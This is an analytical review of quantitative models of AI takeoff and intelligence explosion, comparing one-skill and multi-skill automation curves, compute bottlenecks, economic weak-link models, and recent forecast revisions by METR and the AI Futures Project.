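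In the model, the range of tasks AI can do and the cost of its work both depend on the same technology level, so a laboratory can't choose to improve one over the other. A real laboratory could move researchers from extending what AI can do to making it cheaper. On the baseline figures it would have good reason to, since capability improves three times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency improves only just fast enough. Past growth rates reflect how companies divided their effort when they weren't trying to set off an explosion. Allowing them to shift effort towards efficiency would make an explosion more likely.

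In the model, AI is also equally efficient at every task it can do. In *GATE*, the compute needed to match one worker rises with the difficulty of the task. That seems the safer assumption, at least for tasks AI has only recently learned to do, which may need long reasoning or many attempts. If each new task needs more compute than the last, extending the range lowers average efficiency. An explosion would then be less likely, because there is no margin for a loss of efficiency.

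Tadepalli suggests a policy of capping efficiency returns. In his model, holding them at or below one would rule out an explosion however fast capability improved. The cap would have to lower returns by only about 6% at the baseline but by 60% at the upper end of his interval, and it would be unnecessary at the lower end. A regulator would also have to deal with the overlap that Eth and Davidson describe, in which savings on training become new abilities.

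Ordering tasks by length is the weakest part of the capability estimate. In METR's comparison of different kinds of work, AI performance on computer-use tasks lagged far behind performance on programming tasks of the same length. If AI lags similarly on some parts of AI research, such as judging whether a surprising result is real, a time horizon measured on programming will overstate how quickly AI takes over the last of the human work. METR's tasks are also scored automatically, have a clear scope, and need little outside context. They average 3.2 on METR's 16-point messiness scale.

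There is also very little data on long tasks. Tadepalli estimated *k* from 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, and only 15 of them took longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of all working hours in the sample, and tasks longer than eight hours make up 37%. Doubling the length of task AI can do from four to eight hours would therefore automate half of the remaining work, not 60%. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers *k* to 0.52, and each doubling then automates only about 30% of what is left. Open-source developers' real work gives a *k* of 1.87, or about 73%, but the researchers had asked for tasks of at most two hours, which leaves out longer ones. An explosion depends on what remains once AI can do tasks lasting weeks or months, and none of these samples includes tasks that long.

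The capability condition can still hold under one pessimistic choice. Capability returns are about 1.4 with *k* at 0.52 and everything else at the baseline, and about the same with σ at zero and *k* at its baseline. With both choices together, they fall to about 0.5.

Kwa's model provides a rough outside check on Tadepalli's. On Tadepalli's inputs, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year while the time horizon grows 6.9-fold, so raising the automated share from 50% to 99% would take only about 70 times as much effective compute. Kwa's range for the same step starts at about 1,000-fold. The lower *k* of 0.52 gives about 50,000-fold, near the middle of Kwa's range. Converting his slowest value into Tadepalli's terms gives capability returns of about 0.9, just too low for an explosion. Kwa's values are educated guesses, so they can't show that the baseline is wrong. But the two models disagree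 about the part of the calculation that had seemed secure, and the 85% figure probably depends a good deal on how Tadepalli converts task length into automation.

### Better work counted as cheaper work

Within a single task, Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI that writes outstanding code counts the same as one that writes adequate code at a much lower cost. He acknowledges that he criticised the standard model for the same assumption, but finds it easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

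That seems reasonable for tasks with checkable results, such as speeding up a program, where a computer can pick out the best of a hundred attempts. Choosing a research direction is different, because a hundred mediocre proposals don't add up to a good one, and picking the best of them requires the same judgment that was missing when they were written. On tasks like this, cheaper AI adds less research than it does in the model, so the model's returns to efficiency are too high.

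The price data also introduce an error in the other direction, because they record only how much less it costs to reach a fixed benchmark score. They leave out how much better AI becomes at the same task for the same money, which the model's definition of efficiency includes. If quality is improving quickly, the true growth of efficiency is higher than 0.92.

This omission could be serious if AI surpassed the best human researchers. The model compares AI with people only on whether AI can do a task at all, so it would count superhuman research taste as extra output on one task among many. Because the tasks are complements, extra output on one soon stops helping. But choosing better experiments makes all the later work on those experiments more valuable. Tadepalli says his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste, and including it would raise the chance of an explosion.

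### The missing experiments

In the model, compute is used only to run automated researchers, but AI laboratories also need it to test ideas and train new systems. If research requires experiments and the number of chips for them is fixed, AI could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and a laboratory could still have a growing list of ideas it couldn't test.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, and two ways of measuring compute gave opposite answers. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which means that researchers can readily make up for a shortage of chips. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is indistinguishable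 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers, human or automated, add nothing without more compute.

Experiment compute also affects the calibration. Counting it as a research input alongside staff raises the estimated growth rate of past research effort from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year, because spending on compute grew faster than the workforce. The same AI progress then took more effort, so the estimated returns are lower. Efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8, which is too low for an explosion, while capability returns fall to about 2.6 and stay high enough for one. Tadepalli uses 1.15 as the upper end of his range for research growth, so the simulation covers this correction to past effort but not a future shortage of experiments.

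Eth and Davidson think laboratories might work around such a shortage by running more experiments and training runs each year on the same chips, because better algorithms have reduced the compute each one needs. That would help if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. If they have to test ideas at the scale of the latest models, and those models keep growing in effective compute, much of the saved compute goes into making each experiment larger. The workaround also requires training to become more efficient without larger training runs, and past gains of that kind were small according to the only estimate that isolates them.

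## Modelling several skills that progress at different rates

Tadepalli's model separates the range of tasks AI can do from the cost of its work, but it still assumes that tasks become automatable in a single order. A forecaster who doubts this assumption can model AI as having several skills that grow at different rates, and count a task as automatable once AI has enough of every skill the task needs. Takeoff can then be shorter or longer than in a one-number model.

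### A two-skill example

The baseline model has a single skill that grows by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, with task thresholds spread evenly across four OOMs. It doesn't yet include AI speeding up its own progress. After *t* years, AI can do *t*/4 of all tasks. It reaches 20% after 0.8 years and 100% after four, so takeoff lasts 3.2 years.

Now suppose every task needs two skills, such as technical knowledge and judgment. Each task has a threshold for each skill, and the two thresholds are independent, so a task that needs a great deal of knowledge may need much judgment or little. AI has enough knowledge for *t*/4 of tasks and enough judgment for *t*/4 of tasks. It has enough of both for

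share = (*t*/4)²

The share reaches 20% after 1.8 years, when *t*/4 is about 0.45. It still reaches 100% after four years, so takeoff shortens to 2.2 years. The extra requirement delays the first tasks but not the last ones, because the most demanding tasks already took four years.

If judgment grows only half as fast, the share is (*t*/4) × (*t*/8) for the first four years. The share reaches 20% after 2.5 years and 50% after four. By then AI has enough knowledge for every task, but it doesn't have enough judgment for the last ones until year 8, so takeoff lasts 5.5 years.

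The table adds two cases. In one, either skill is enough for any task. In the other, half the tasks need only the first skill and half need only the second.

| What tasks need | Year of 20% | Year of 50% | Year of 100% | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4 | 3.2 years |
| Both of two equally fast skills | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.2 years |
| Both, with the second half as fast | 2.5 | 4.0 | 8 | 5.5 years |
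| Either of two equally fast skills | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4 | 3.6 years |
| One skill each, with the second half as fast | 1.1 | 2.7 | 8 | 6.9 years |

Davidson's shorter post claims in a footnote that a one-dimensional model predicts a faster takeoff. That is true in some of these cases, but not when every task needs five independent skills and all of them grow by one OOM a year. Takeoff then takes only 1.1 years.

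The length of takeoff also depends on how the two skills' thresholds are related across tasks. If every task needs equal amounts of both skills, the second skill makes no difference, and takeoff again takes 3.2 years. If the tasks that need the most knowledge need the least judgment, so that each task's two thresholds add up to four OOMs, AI can't do any tasks until year 2. It then goes from doing 20% of tasks to 100% in 1.6 years.

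These figures change if there is feedback, with automation speeding up both skills equally according to Amdahl's law. With one skill, full automation comes after 2.0 years and takeoff lasts 1.3 years. With two equally fast skills, takeoff shortens to 1.0 years, but full automation comes eight months later because AI helps less early on. With the slower second skill, takeoff lasts 2.0 years.

Feedback has much less effect if it doesn't speed up the slower skill. Suppose judgment comes only from experience that can't be accelerated, so automation speeds up only the growth of knowledge. Full automation still comes in year 8. Takeoff lasts 5.6 years, slightly longer than with no feedback, because AI reaches 20% automation a little earlier.

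### When skills advance in a fixed mix

A single number can still work when AI has many skills. Suppose the level of judgment is always half the level of knowledge, as in the third row of the table. A task that needs 1.5 OOMs of knowledge and one OOM of judgment becomes automatable when knowledge reaches two OOMs, because judgment then reaches one. Every task therefore has a single threshold on the knowledge scale, which is the higher of its knowledge threshold and twice its judgment threshold.

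Even when AI has several skills, tasks become automatable in a single order whenever every skill depends only on some quantity *z* and never falls as *z* rises. Each of a task's requirements then corresponds to a level of *z*, and the highest of these levels is the task's threshold.

Any index that rises with *z* gives the same automation curve with different labels on the axis. In the example, until knowledge is sufficient for every task, the share of tasks is *s*²/32 if the forecaster measures knowledge, *s*, and *a*²/18 if the forecaster measures the average of the two skills, *a*. When the share reaches 20%, knowledge is at 2.5 and the average is at 1.9. Someone who knows only the average can still forecast correctly, even without knowing how many skills it combines.

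The skills don't have to keep the same ratio for a single number to work. Judgment could stall for a while and then catch up, provided every future system with a given level of knowledge has the judgment that the curve gives for that level. Feedback that speeds up all skills equally isn't a problem either, because AI still passes through the same combinations of skills, only sooner.

The curve fails when the mix changes. Suppose both skills grow by one OOM a year for two years, and a forecaster fits share = (*a*/4)² to the results. At that point AI can do 25% of tasks. Then two different things might happen:

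- Laboratories start training mainly for coding and AI research, so the first skill grows by 1.5 OOMs a year and the second by 0.5. The average still rises by one OOM a year.
- Training runs stop growing. The first skill had been getting 0.8 of its yearly OOM from larger runs and 0.2 from better software, and the second had been getting 0.2 and 0.8. The average now rises by 0.5 OOMs a year.

The forecaster knows the new growth rate of the average in both cases and puts it into the old curve.

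| | Training for coding: forecast | Training for coding: actual | No compute growth: forecast | No compute growth: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 56% | 55% | 39% | 39% |
| Year 4 | 100% | 75% | 56% | 54% |
| Year 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Full automation | year 4 | year 6 | year 6 | year 12 |

The old curve is almost right at first, because the faster skill makes up for the slower one. Once the faster skill is sufficient for every task, improving it further raises the average but doesn't automate any more tasks. A forecaster who checks the curve a year after the change will find it fits well and may wrongly conclude the change didn't matter.

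An index that gives more weight to coding becomes inaccurate sooner. If the first skill has 80% of the weight, the index rises by 1.3 OOMs per year once laboratories change their training, and the curve gives 68% in year 3 instead of 55%. But a forecaster would notice the error only by measuring the true share of automatable tasks, which is much harder than running benchmarks.

Developers have a reason to correct the imbalance, since customers pay for finished work and a lagging skill stops AI from finishing it. If developers doubled the growth of judgment from year 4 in the earlier half-speed example, full automation would come in year 6 instead of year 8. A curve fitted to the earlier years would then predict full automation too late. Developers can make this correction only where effort can speed up the lagging skill. A company can pay lawyers to produce training examples, but it can't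 get the results of a ten-year medical study in one year.

### Coding and research taste

The AI Futures Model partly separates coding from research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, while automating research taste makes each experiment more valuable. The model's first stage ends with Automated Coder, and the second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself without them.

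The better AI's research taste is when coding is automated, the shorter the second stage. The model's original settings give the median researcher a taste of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand researcher a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. In the model, AI takes over from every researcher whose taste is worse than its own. With these settings, automated taste contributes little until AI approaches the best researchers. An AI at the human median would raise a company's average taste by only about 12%, while one that matched the one-in-a-thousand researcher would multiply it by about 3.4.

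The third stage can accelerate through taste alone, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. In simplified form, the model's equation for software progress is

growth rate of software efficiency = taste × experiment throughput ÷ (software efficiency)^β

As in Kwa's model, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, so faster coding no longer produces more experiments and throughput stays constant. If taste rises in proportion to (software efficiency)^*m*, the growth rate is proportional to (software efficiency)^(*m* − β). Progress accelerates if *m* is greater than β.

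With β at 0.5 and *m* at 0.6, for example, a tenfold gain in software efficiency raises the growth rate by 26%, so the next tenfold gain takes about a fifth less time. With *m* at 0.4, that next gain takes 26% more time. The condition holds in 38% of simulations with the parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. Many of the other simulations still reach superintelligence quickly.

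There is little evidence about *m*. An *m* of 0.5 means that each OOM of effective compute multiplies taste by about 3.2, which is 2.7 standard deviations on the scale of human researchers. A few OOMs would take AI well beyond any person. The formula implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would get about 45 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, but this can't be checked because no such researcher exists. Early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, which led Lifland to assume somewhat faster progress. However, the evaluation uses tasks with checkable answers, which choices of research direction often lack.

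The model has two skills, coding and research taste, but effective compute drives both. They advance in a fixed mix, so the condition for using a single number still holds. Adding the second skill lets the model represent a long or short gap between automated coding and automated research, but not two companies with equal effective compute where one is better at coding and the other has better taste. This limitation would matter less if coding and taste turned out to be two ends of one range, from small pieces of research to large ones.

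Brendan Halstead, who also works on the model, thinks "epistemics and alignment", which are outside it, could plausibly be the lagging skills that hold back Automated Coder. An AI might write excellent code but misjudge whether its evidence supports a conclusion, or do something its users didn't intend. People would then have to keep checking its work. Halstead notes that measurements of coding uplift should already reflect these problems, because the problems have reduced the uplift so far.

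That reply is only partly reassuring, because a lagging skill can slow progress much more later on. In the half-speed example, AI adds 25 percentage points of tasks a year just before year 4 and 12.5 just after, though neither skill's growth rate changes. A forecaster could not have predicted this slowdown from the earlier trend, even though that trend already included the slower skill. Halstead lowered the model's probability of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because of such omissions.

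### Easy and hard discoveries

A model can also need a second number for what researchers have left to discover. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while AI agents (systems that work on their own) can reach only those up to a certain height. If λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then

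share of apples remaining = λ × e^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*h*)

Here *h* and *a* measure how much people and agents have searched. Agents speed up the first term but do nothing for the second.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and search ten times as fast as people for the same money, so that one unit of money buys either *a* = 5 of agent search or *h* = 0.5 of human search. With one unit, agents pick 60% of the apples and people pick 39%. With a second unit, people reach 63%, while agents stay at 60%. If a company spends two units on people and then one on agents, the agents raise the total from 63% to about 85%, and further spending on them adds almost nothing.

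AI can therefore improve on the best human work without replacing the people who did it. Cunningham and Shetty estimated, on a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by about as much as a month of professional work. Running the agents a second time would not add another month's progress. The measured time horizon will also be longer on a problem that agents have never worked on than on one where they have already made the easy improvements.

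Most takeoff models summarise the state of research in one number, such as software efficiency. In these models, two companies with equal efficiency have the same prospects, even if one has used up its easy improvements and the other hasn't. Better AI also speeds up progress permanently. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, a new generation of agents produces a jump, after which human research continues at its old proportional rate until stronger agents arrive. Cunningham and Shetty doubt that the AI Futures Model could reproduce this behaviour, because it also uses a single number for software efficiency.

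Some examples fit the forecasting model. In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two changes made with AI help saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, while Muon, a new training method that people invented, saved 21%. These examples can't show how capable later systems will be, since the forecasting model already predicts that each generation will be more capable.

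They also don't rule out steady acceleration. If companies release stronger systems every few months, the jumps blend into a smooth curve. Human discoveries may also open up new easy improvements, which the basic model leaves out.

The model can produce recursive self-improvement if the apples make the agents taller. Suppose each generation picks everything within its reach, and the total harvest determines the reach of the next. Progress continues without people if

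density of apples at the current height × extra height per apple > 1

For example, suppose raising the agents' reach by 10 percentage points lets them find improvements that raise the next generation's reach by 12. If that ratio stays the same, each rise is larger than the last. If the second rise is only 8 points and that ratio stays the same, the rises shrink and add up to 50 points, including the first 10.

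The outcome depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities, which we can't learn from a record of total software progress. Cunningham and Shetty guess that there are relatively many easy improvements in prompting and in the software that surrounds a model, where agents can test ideas cheaply. They expect fewer in the first stage of training, where testing whether an idea works at scale is expensive.

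### AI research and the rest of the economy

Progress can differ between kinds of work as well as between skills. Davidson lets AI research have lower task thresholds than the rest of the economy, which gives his model two automation curves driven by the same effective-compute number. His simulation gives separate takeoff results for each.

| Percentile | Takeoff in the general economy | Takeoff in software and hardware research |
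|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years |

Takeoff is longer in research than in the wider economy, even though research is easier to automate. AI reaches 20% of research tasks early, when automation is still giving little help to AI research. By the time it reaches 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it may already do most of AI research, so takeoff there is fast from the start. Timing also explains the case of equally fast skills, where an extra requirement shortened takeoff by delaying its start.

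The head start of AI research is a fixed input in each run. If laboratories trained their systems more heavily for AI research, the head start would be larger at the same effective compute, but the model cannot represent this.

The models are less able to represent physical work. In Davidson's model, 100% automation covers only cognitive tasks. *GATE* covers all labour with one straight line and acknowledges that it doesn't capture how automation differs between manual and cognitive tasks, or between routine and non-routine ones. "Full automation" therefore means different things in the two models.

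For example, suppose half of all tasks need only mental skill and the other half need physical skill as well. Mental skill grows by one OOM a year and physical skill by a fifth of that. (METR's estimates for programming and self-driving suggest a lag of roughly this kind, though they compare separate systems.) Thresholds are again spread evenly and independently across four OOMs. Takeoff then runs from year 0.8 to year 4 for the purely mental tasks, and from year 1.5 to year 20 for all tasks together. The same AI's takeoff therefore lasts about three years or more than eighteen, depending on which tasks are counted.

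The lag could shrink once AI can do all mental work, because abundant AI engineers could design better robots and factories. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the AI Futures Model does, partly because of the automation of hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. The model gives a 43% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, which he raises to 60%. He raises the one-year chance only from 26% to 30%, because hardware takes longer to build than software.

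Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these links as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop between the research sectors, while higher output creates an economic loop by funding larger research budgets. If the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

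A made-up example shows why combining two sectors into one number could mislead. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency slows software progress by 19%, because the remaining ideas are harder, and each doubling of chip performance slows chip progress by 29%. Neither sector can accelerate alone. But suppose a doubling of chip performance also speeds up software research by 32%, and a doubling of software efficiency speeds up chip research by 52%. After both have doubled, both grow about 7% faster than before. A forecaster who studied either sector with the other held fixed would wrongly conclude that progress must slow down.

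In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks don't reverse the result if automation spreads to more tasks quickly enough. The argument depends heavily on this condition, because a lagging skill would stop automation from spreading.

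Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, about 65% for the chip technology loop and about 80% for the chip production loop. A takeoff based on chip production may thus be more likely to keep accelerating than one based on software, but it would probably be slower to start because chip production needs the most physical work of the three.

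### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start instead with the tasks that hold the economy back, which they call weak links. In their model, either machines or people can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches, the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at the task faster than people would have.

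In every sector of the United States economy studied, machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Under the study's main assumptions, if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have helped little, because the tasks people still did would have limited output.

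The paper estimates when tasks became automated by asking ChatGPT, which it calls a heroic measurement. Halving the resulting estimate of the pace of automation cuts the machines' advantage in private business as a whole from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The same framework gives a limit on what AI could add if it did some tasks in unlimited amounts and everything else stayed the same:

output gain = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

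Here *s* is the share of national income that now pays for those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti suppose that mental work accounts for a third of income. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited AI doing all mental work would raise output by just under 20%. At 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would rise to 3.4 times its original level.

The small first figure depends on the formula holding the output of all other tasks fixed, so that people who used to do mental work add nothing elsewhere. A forecaster might not accept that assumption. If those people could move to the remaining tasks without their work losing value, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 could reach about 78%. Davidson's guess of a sixfold rise without additional machinery is still far higher, and the two sides differ over the elasticity and how much work counts as cognitive.

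Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation raises output, a fixed share of output pays for research, and research improves machines, which take over more tasks. If machines keep improving at the pace seen in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

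They also vary what happens at the top of the automation curve. In one version people keep 3% of tasks forever, in another their share shrinks towards zero, and in the last they keep none. In the slower calibration, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years because the economy takes so long to reach the top of the curve. In takeoff models, by contrast, the top of the curve made a large difference.

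The slow growth in the forward simulation comes from the low elasticity and the historical pace of automation. It doesn't come from giving AI several skills, since a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task and tasks become automatable in one order. Research also uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI research can't become fully automated while other work lags behind. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI research is already fully automated. That difference probably explains much of the gap between their singularity within six years and the forward simulation's 2.5% growth in 2075, but neither simulation was run from the other's starting point.

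Benjamin Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that measuring each research field separately could narrow the disagreement. He identifies three quantities that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. The same AI might do 90% of the work in designing software but 50% of the work in developing a cancer drug, which still requires trials in patients. Under Amdahl's law, it could speed up software design at most tenfold and drug development at most twofold.

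Lagging skills delay some effects of AI more than others. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that faster economic growth requires AI to automate the vast majority of weak links, while someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering but poor at most other work might add little to national output, yet it could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Forecasts of misuse may therefore depend on the fastest-progressing skill, even though forecasts of economic growth depend mainly on the slowest essential one.

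## Deciding when one number is enough

A takeoff model with several skills or inputs can represent things that a one-number model can't, but it needs more numbers, most of which nobody has measured. Whether the extra detail improves a forecast depends on the question and the available data.

### The case for a simple model

Every pair of skills in a model needs an assumption about how their thresholds are related across tasks, so two skills need one assumption and five need ten. In the earlier example with two equally fast skills, changing that assumption alone could double the length of takeoff. There are no data on which assumption is closest to real work, so the forecaster has to guess.

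A one-number model also involves a guess. In the example, it gives the same answer as assuming that every task needs equal amounts of both skills. But a reader can easily find and dispute that one assumption.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a model simple enough to check by hand. It assumes that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially, and it has three parameters. Kokotajlo's median estimates for them were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. With these values, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the result changes when one of his estimates is replaced.

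| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at Automated Coder, from the full AI Futures Model | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.2 today, the top of the range in a METR study | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today, the bottom of that range | 44 | April 2030 |

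METR thinks its study understated uplift because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Even so, today's uplift changes the date more than the other two parameters do, and it is the one researchers could measure now.

Kwa makes a similar case for the eight-parameter model he built for METR. He grants that complex models can be more accurate, but they can also be harder to understand, more sensitive to their assumptions and more prone to overfitting, or matching accidents in the data that won't recur. His model leaves out details such as time horizons and research taste but still forecasts nearly complete automation of AI research in the early 2030s, so he concludes that the 33-parameter AI Futures Model is fairly robust to simplification.

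The comparison shows that dropping those details doesn't move the forecast dates very far. But it can't test the one-number assumption, because the automated share depends on effective compute in both models. If AI's judgment improved much more slowly than its coding, neither model would account for the delay. Their inputs also overlap, since Kwa's path for compute after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. He suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But he formed that view by trying variations on the AI Futures Model, which are a narrow sample of reasonable models.

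### An economist's review of *GATE*

Modeling hardware and software separately is worth the extra detail because the difference between them matters for decisions about when to invest. Better chips improve only the machines that companies buy afterwards, while better software improves every machine already running. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised *GATE* for including this difference, which to his knowledge no earlier model had done.

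One critic's main objection to *GATE* was that it keeps the relationship between human and AI labour fixed. AI that now does routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them, so the elasticity of substitution could change during the forecast. This elasticity has a large effect on the results. Adding more skills to a model doesn't solve the problem if the elasticity stays constant.

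Golub also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, and asked for a discussion of what follows from ignoring new kinds of work. He found the trade-off between training and running compute poorly explained. He recommended publication, but said he hadn't understood the central idea clearly enough to explain it briefly to a colleague. He suggested adding a simpler model that isolates one mechanism.

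### The track record

Forecasters have used computing power to predict human-level AI for decades. In about 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s, using comparisons with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the method's record surprisingly good. But that judgment compares old forecasts with what people expect now, and some of those expectations come from the same method.

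According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model, with the settings he first chose, predicted that AI would be able to do every cognitive task in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE*'s median parameters give 2034. Davidson's forecast changed because of how fast effective compute grew, so the change doesn't test his automation curve.

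The AI Futures Project has revised its own forecasts several times. The table gives median dates for Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New equations, with less help from AI before full coding automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Little change | Little change | Uplift and revenue added as methods |

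The first revision came mostly from changes to the model rather than new evidence. In April, the AI Futures Project again corrected a growth rate, this time its estimate of how fast time horizons were doubling. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to four, which brings the date forward by 15 months if AI needs ten more doublings.

Other forecasters made the same kind of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January 2026 she expected the longest time horizon measured by METR to grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within two months, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a range of 5 to 66. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Almost every group had expected slower progress, and only the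 leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

The AI Futures Project also compares events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged over categories of prediction. The mean over individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. By August the estimate was 70–90%, after the project had added newer data and dropped some old predictions. Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

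The differences between measures are more useful for judging the one-number assumption than the average pace, which tests growth rates. Uplift was far behind the other measures, though partly because the project had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. If benchmarks kept pace with the scenario while uplift fell further behind, a curve fitted to the earlier relationship between benchmarks and uplift would be wrong even if the average pace were exactly right.

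### Three methods that agree

The August update estimated when Automated Coder would arrive using time horizons, coding uplift and revenue separately, and the three dates nearly matched. This struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would produce, and he became slightly more confident in the forecast.

The three methods rely on different measurements, so if METR's test tasks were unrepresentative of real programming, revenue figures wouldn't have the same flaw. But each method estimates the effective compute at which Automated Coder arrives, and the model uses the same growth path to turn all three estimates into dates. Suppose the methods put Automated Coder 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 years away at today's growth rate, and growth halves after one year. The waits become 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4 years, so all three forecasts were about a year too early even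 though they agreed with one another.

Much of the evidence also comes from one company. Anthropic's staff surveys supplied the trend in uplift, its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and its Claude models had set recent records for time horizon. If the company's focus on coding drove all three, they would rise together even if AI was not improving as fast at other work.

The revenue trend also depends on which companies a forecaster counts. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share rose. The AI Futures Project uses only the leading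 company's revenue and assumes it will grow five- to sevenfold a year, because it expects the tenfold trend to slow.

The same people chose the parameters for all three methods. The project concedes that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. The agreement between the methods is modest evidence that the threshold for automated coding is roughly right. It is not evidence about whether other skills advance in step with coding, because all three methods estimate when the same coding milestone will be reached.

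### Faster progress at Anthropic

Within three months, new evidence cast doubt on the August forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

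The estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November and even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The whole group now expects one in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

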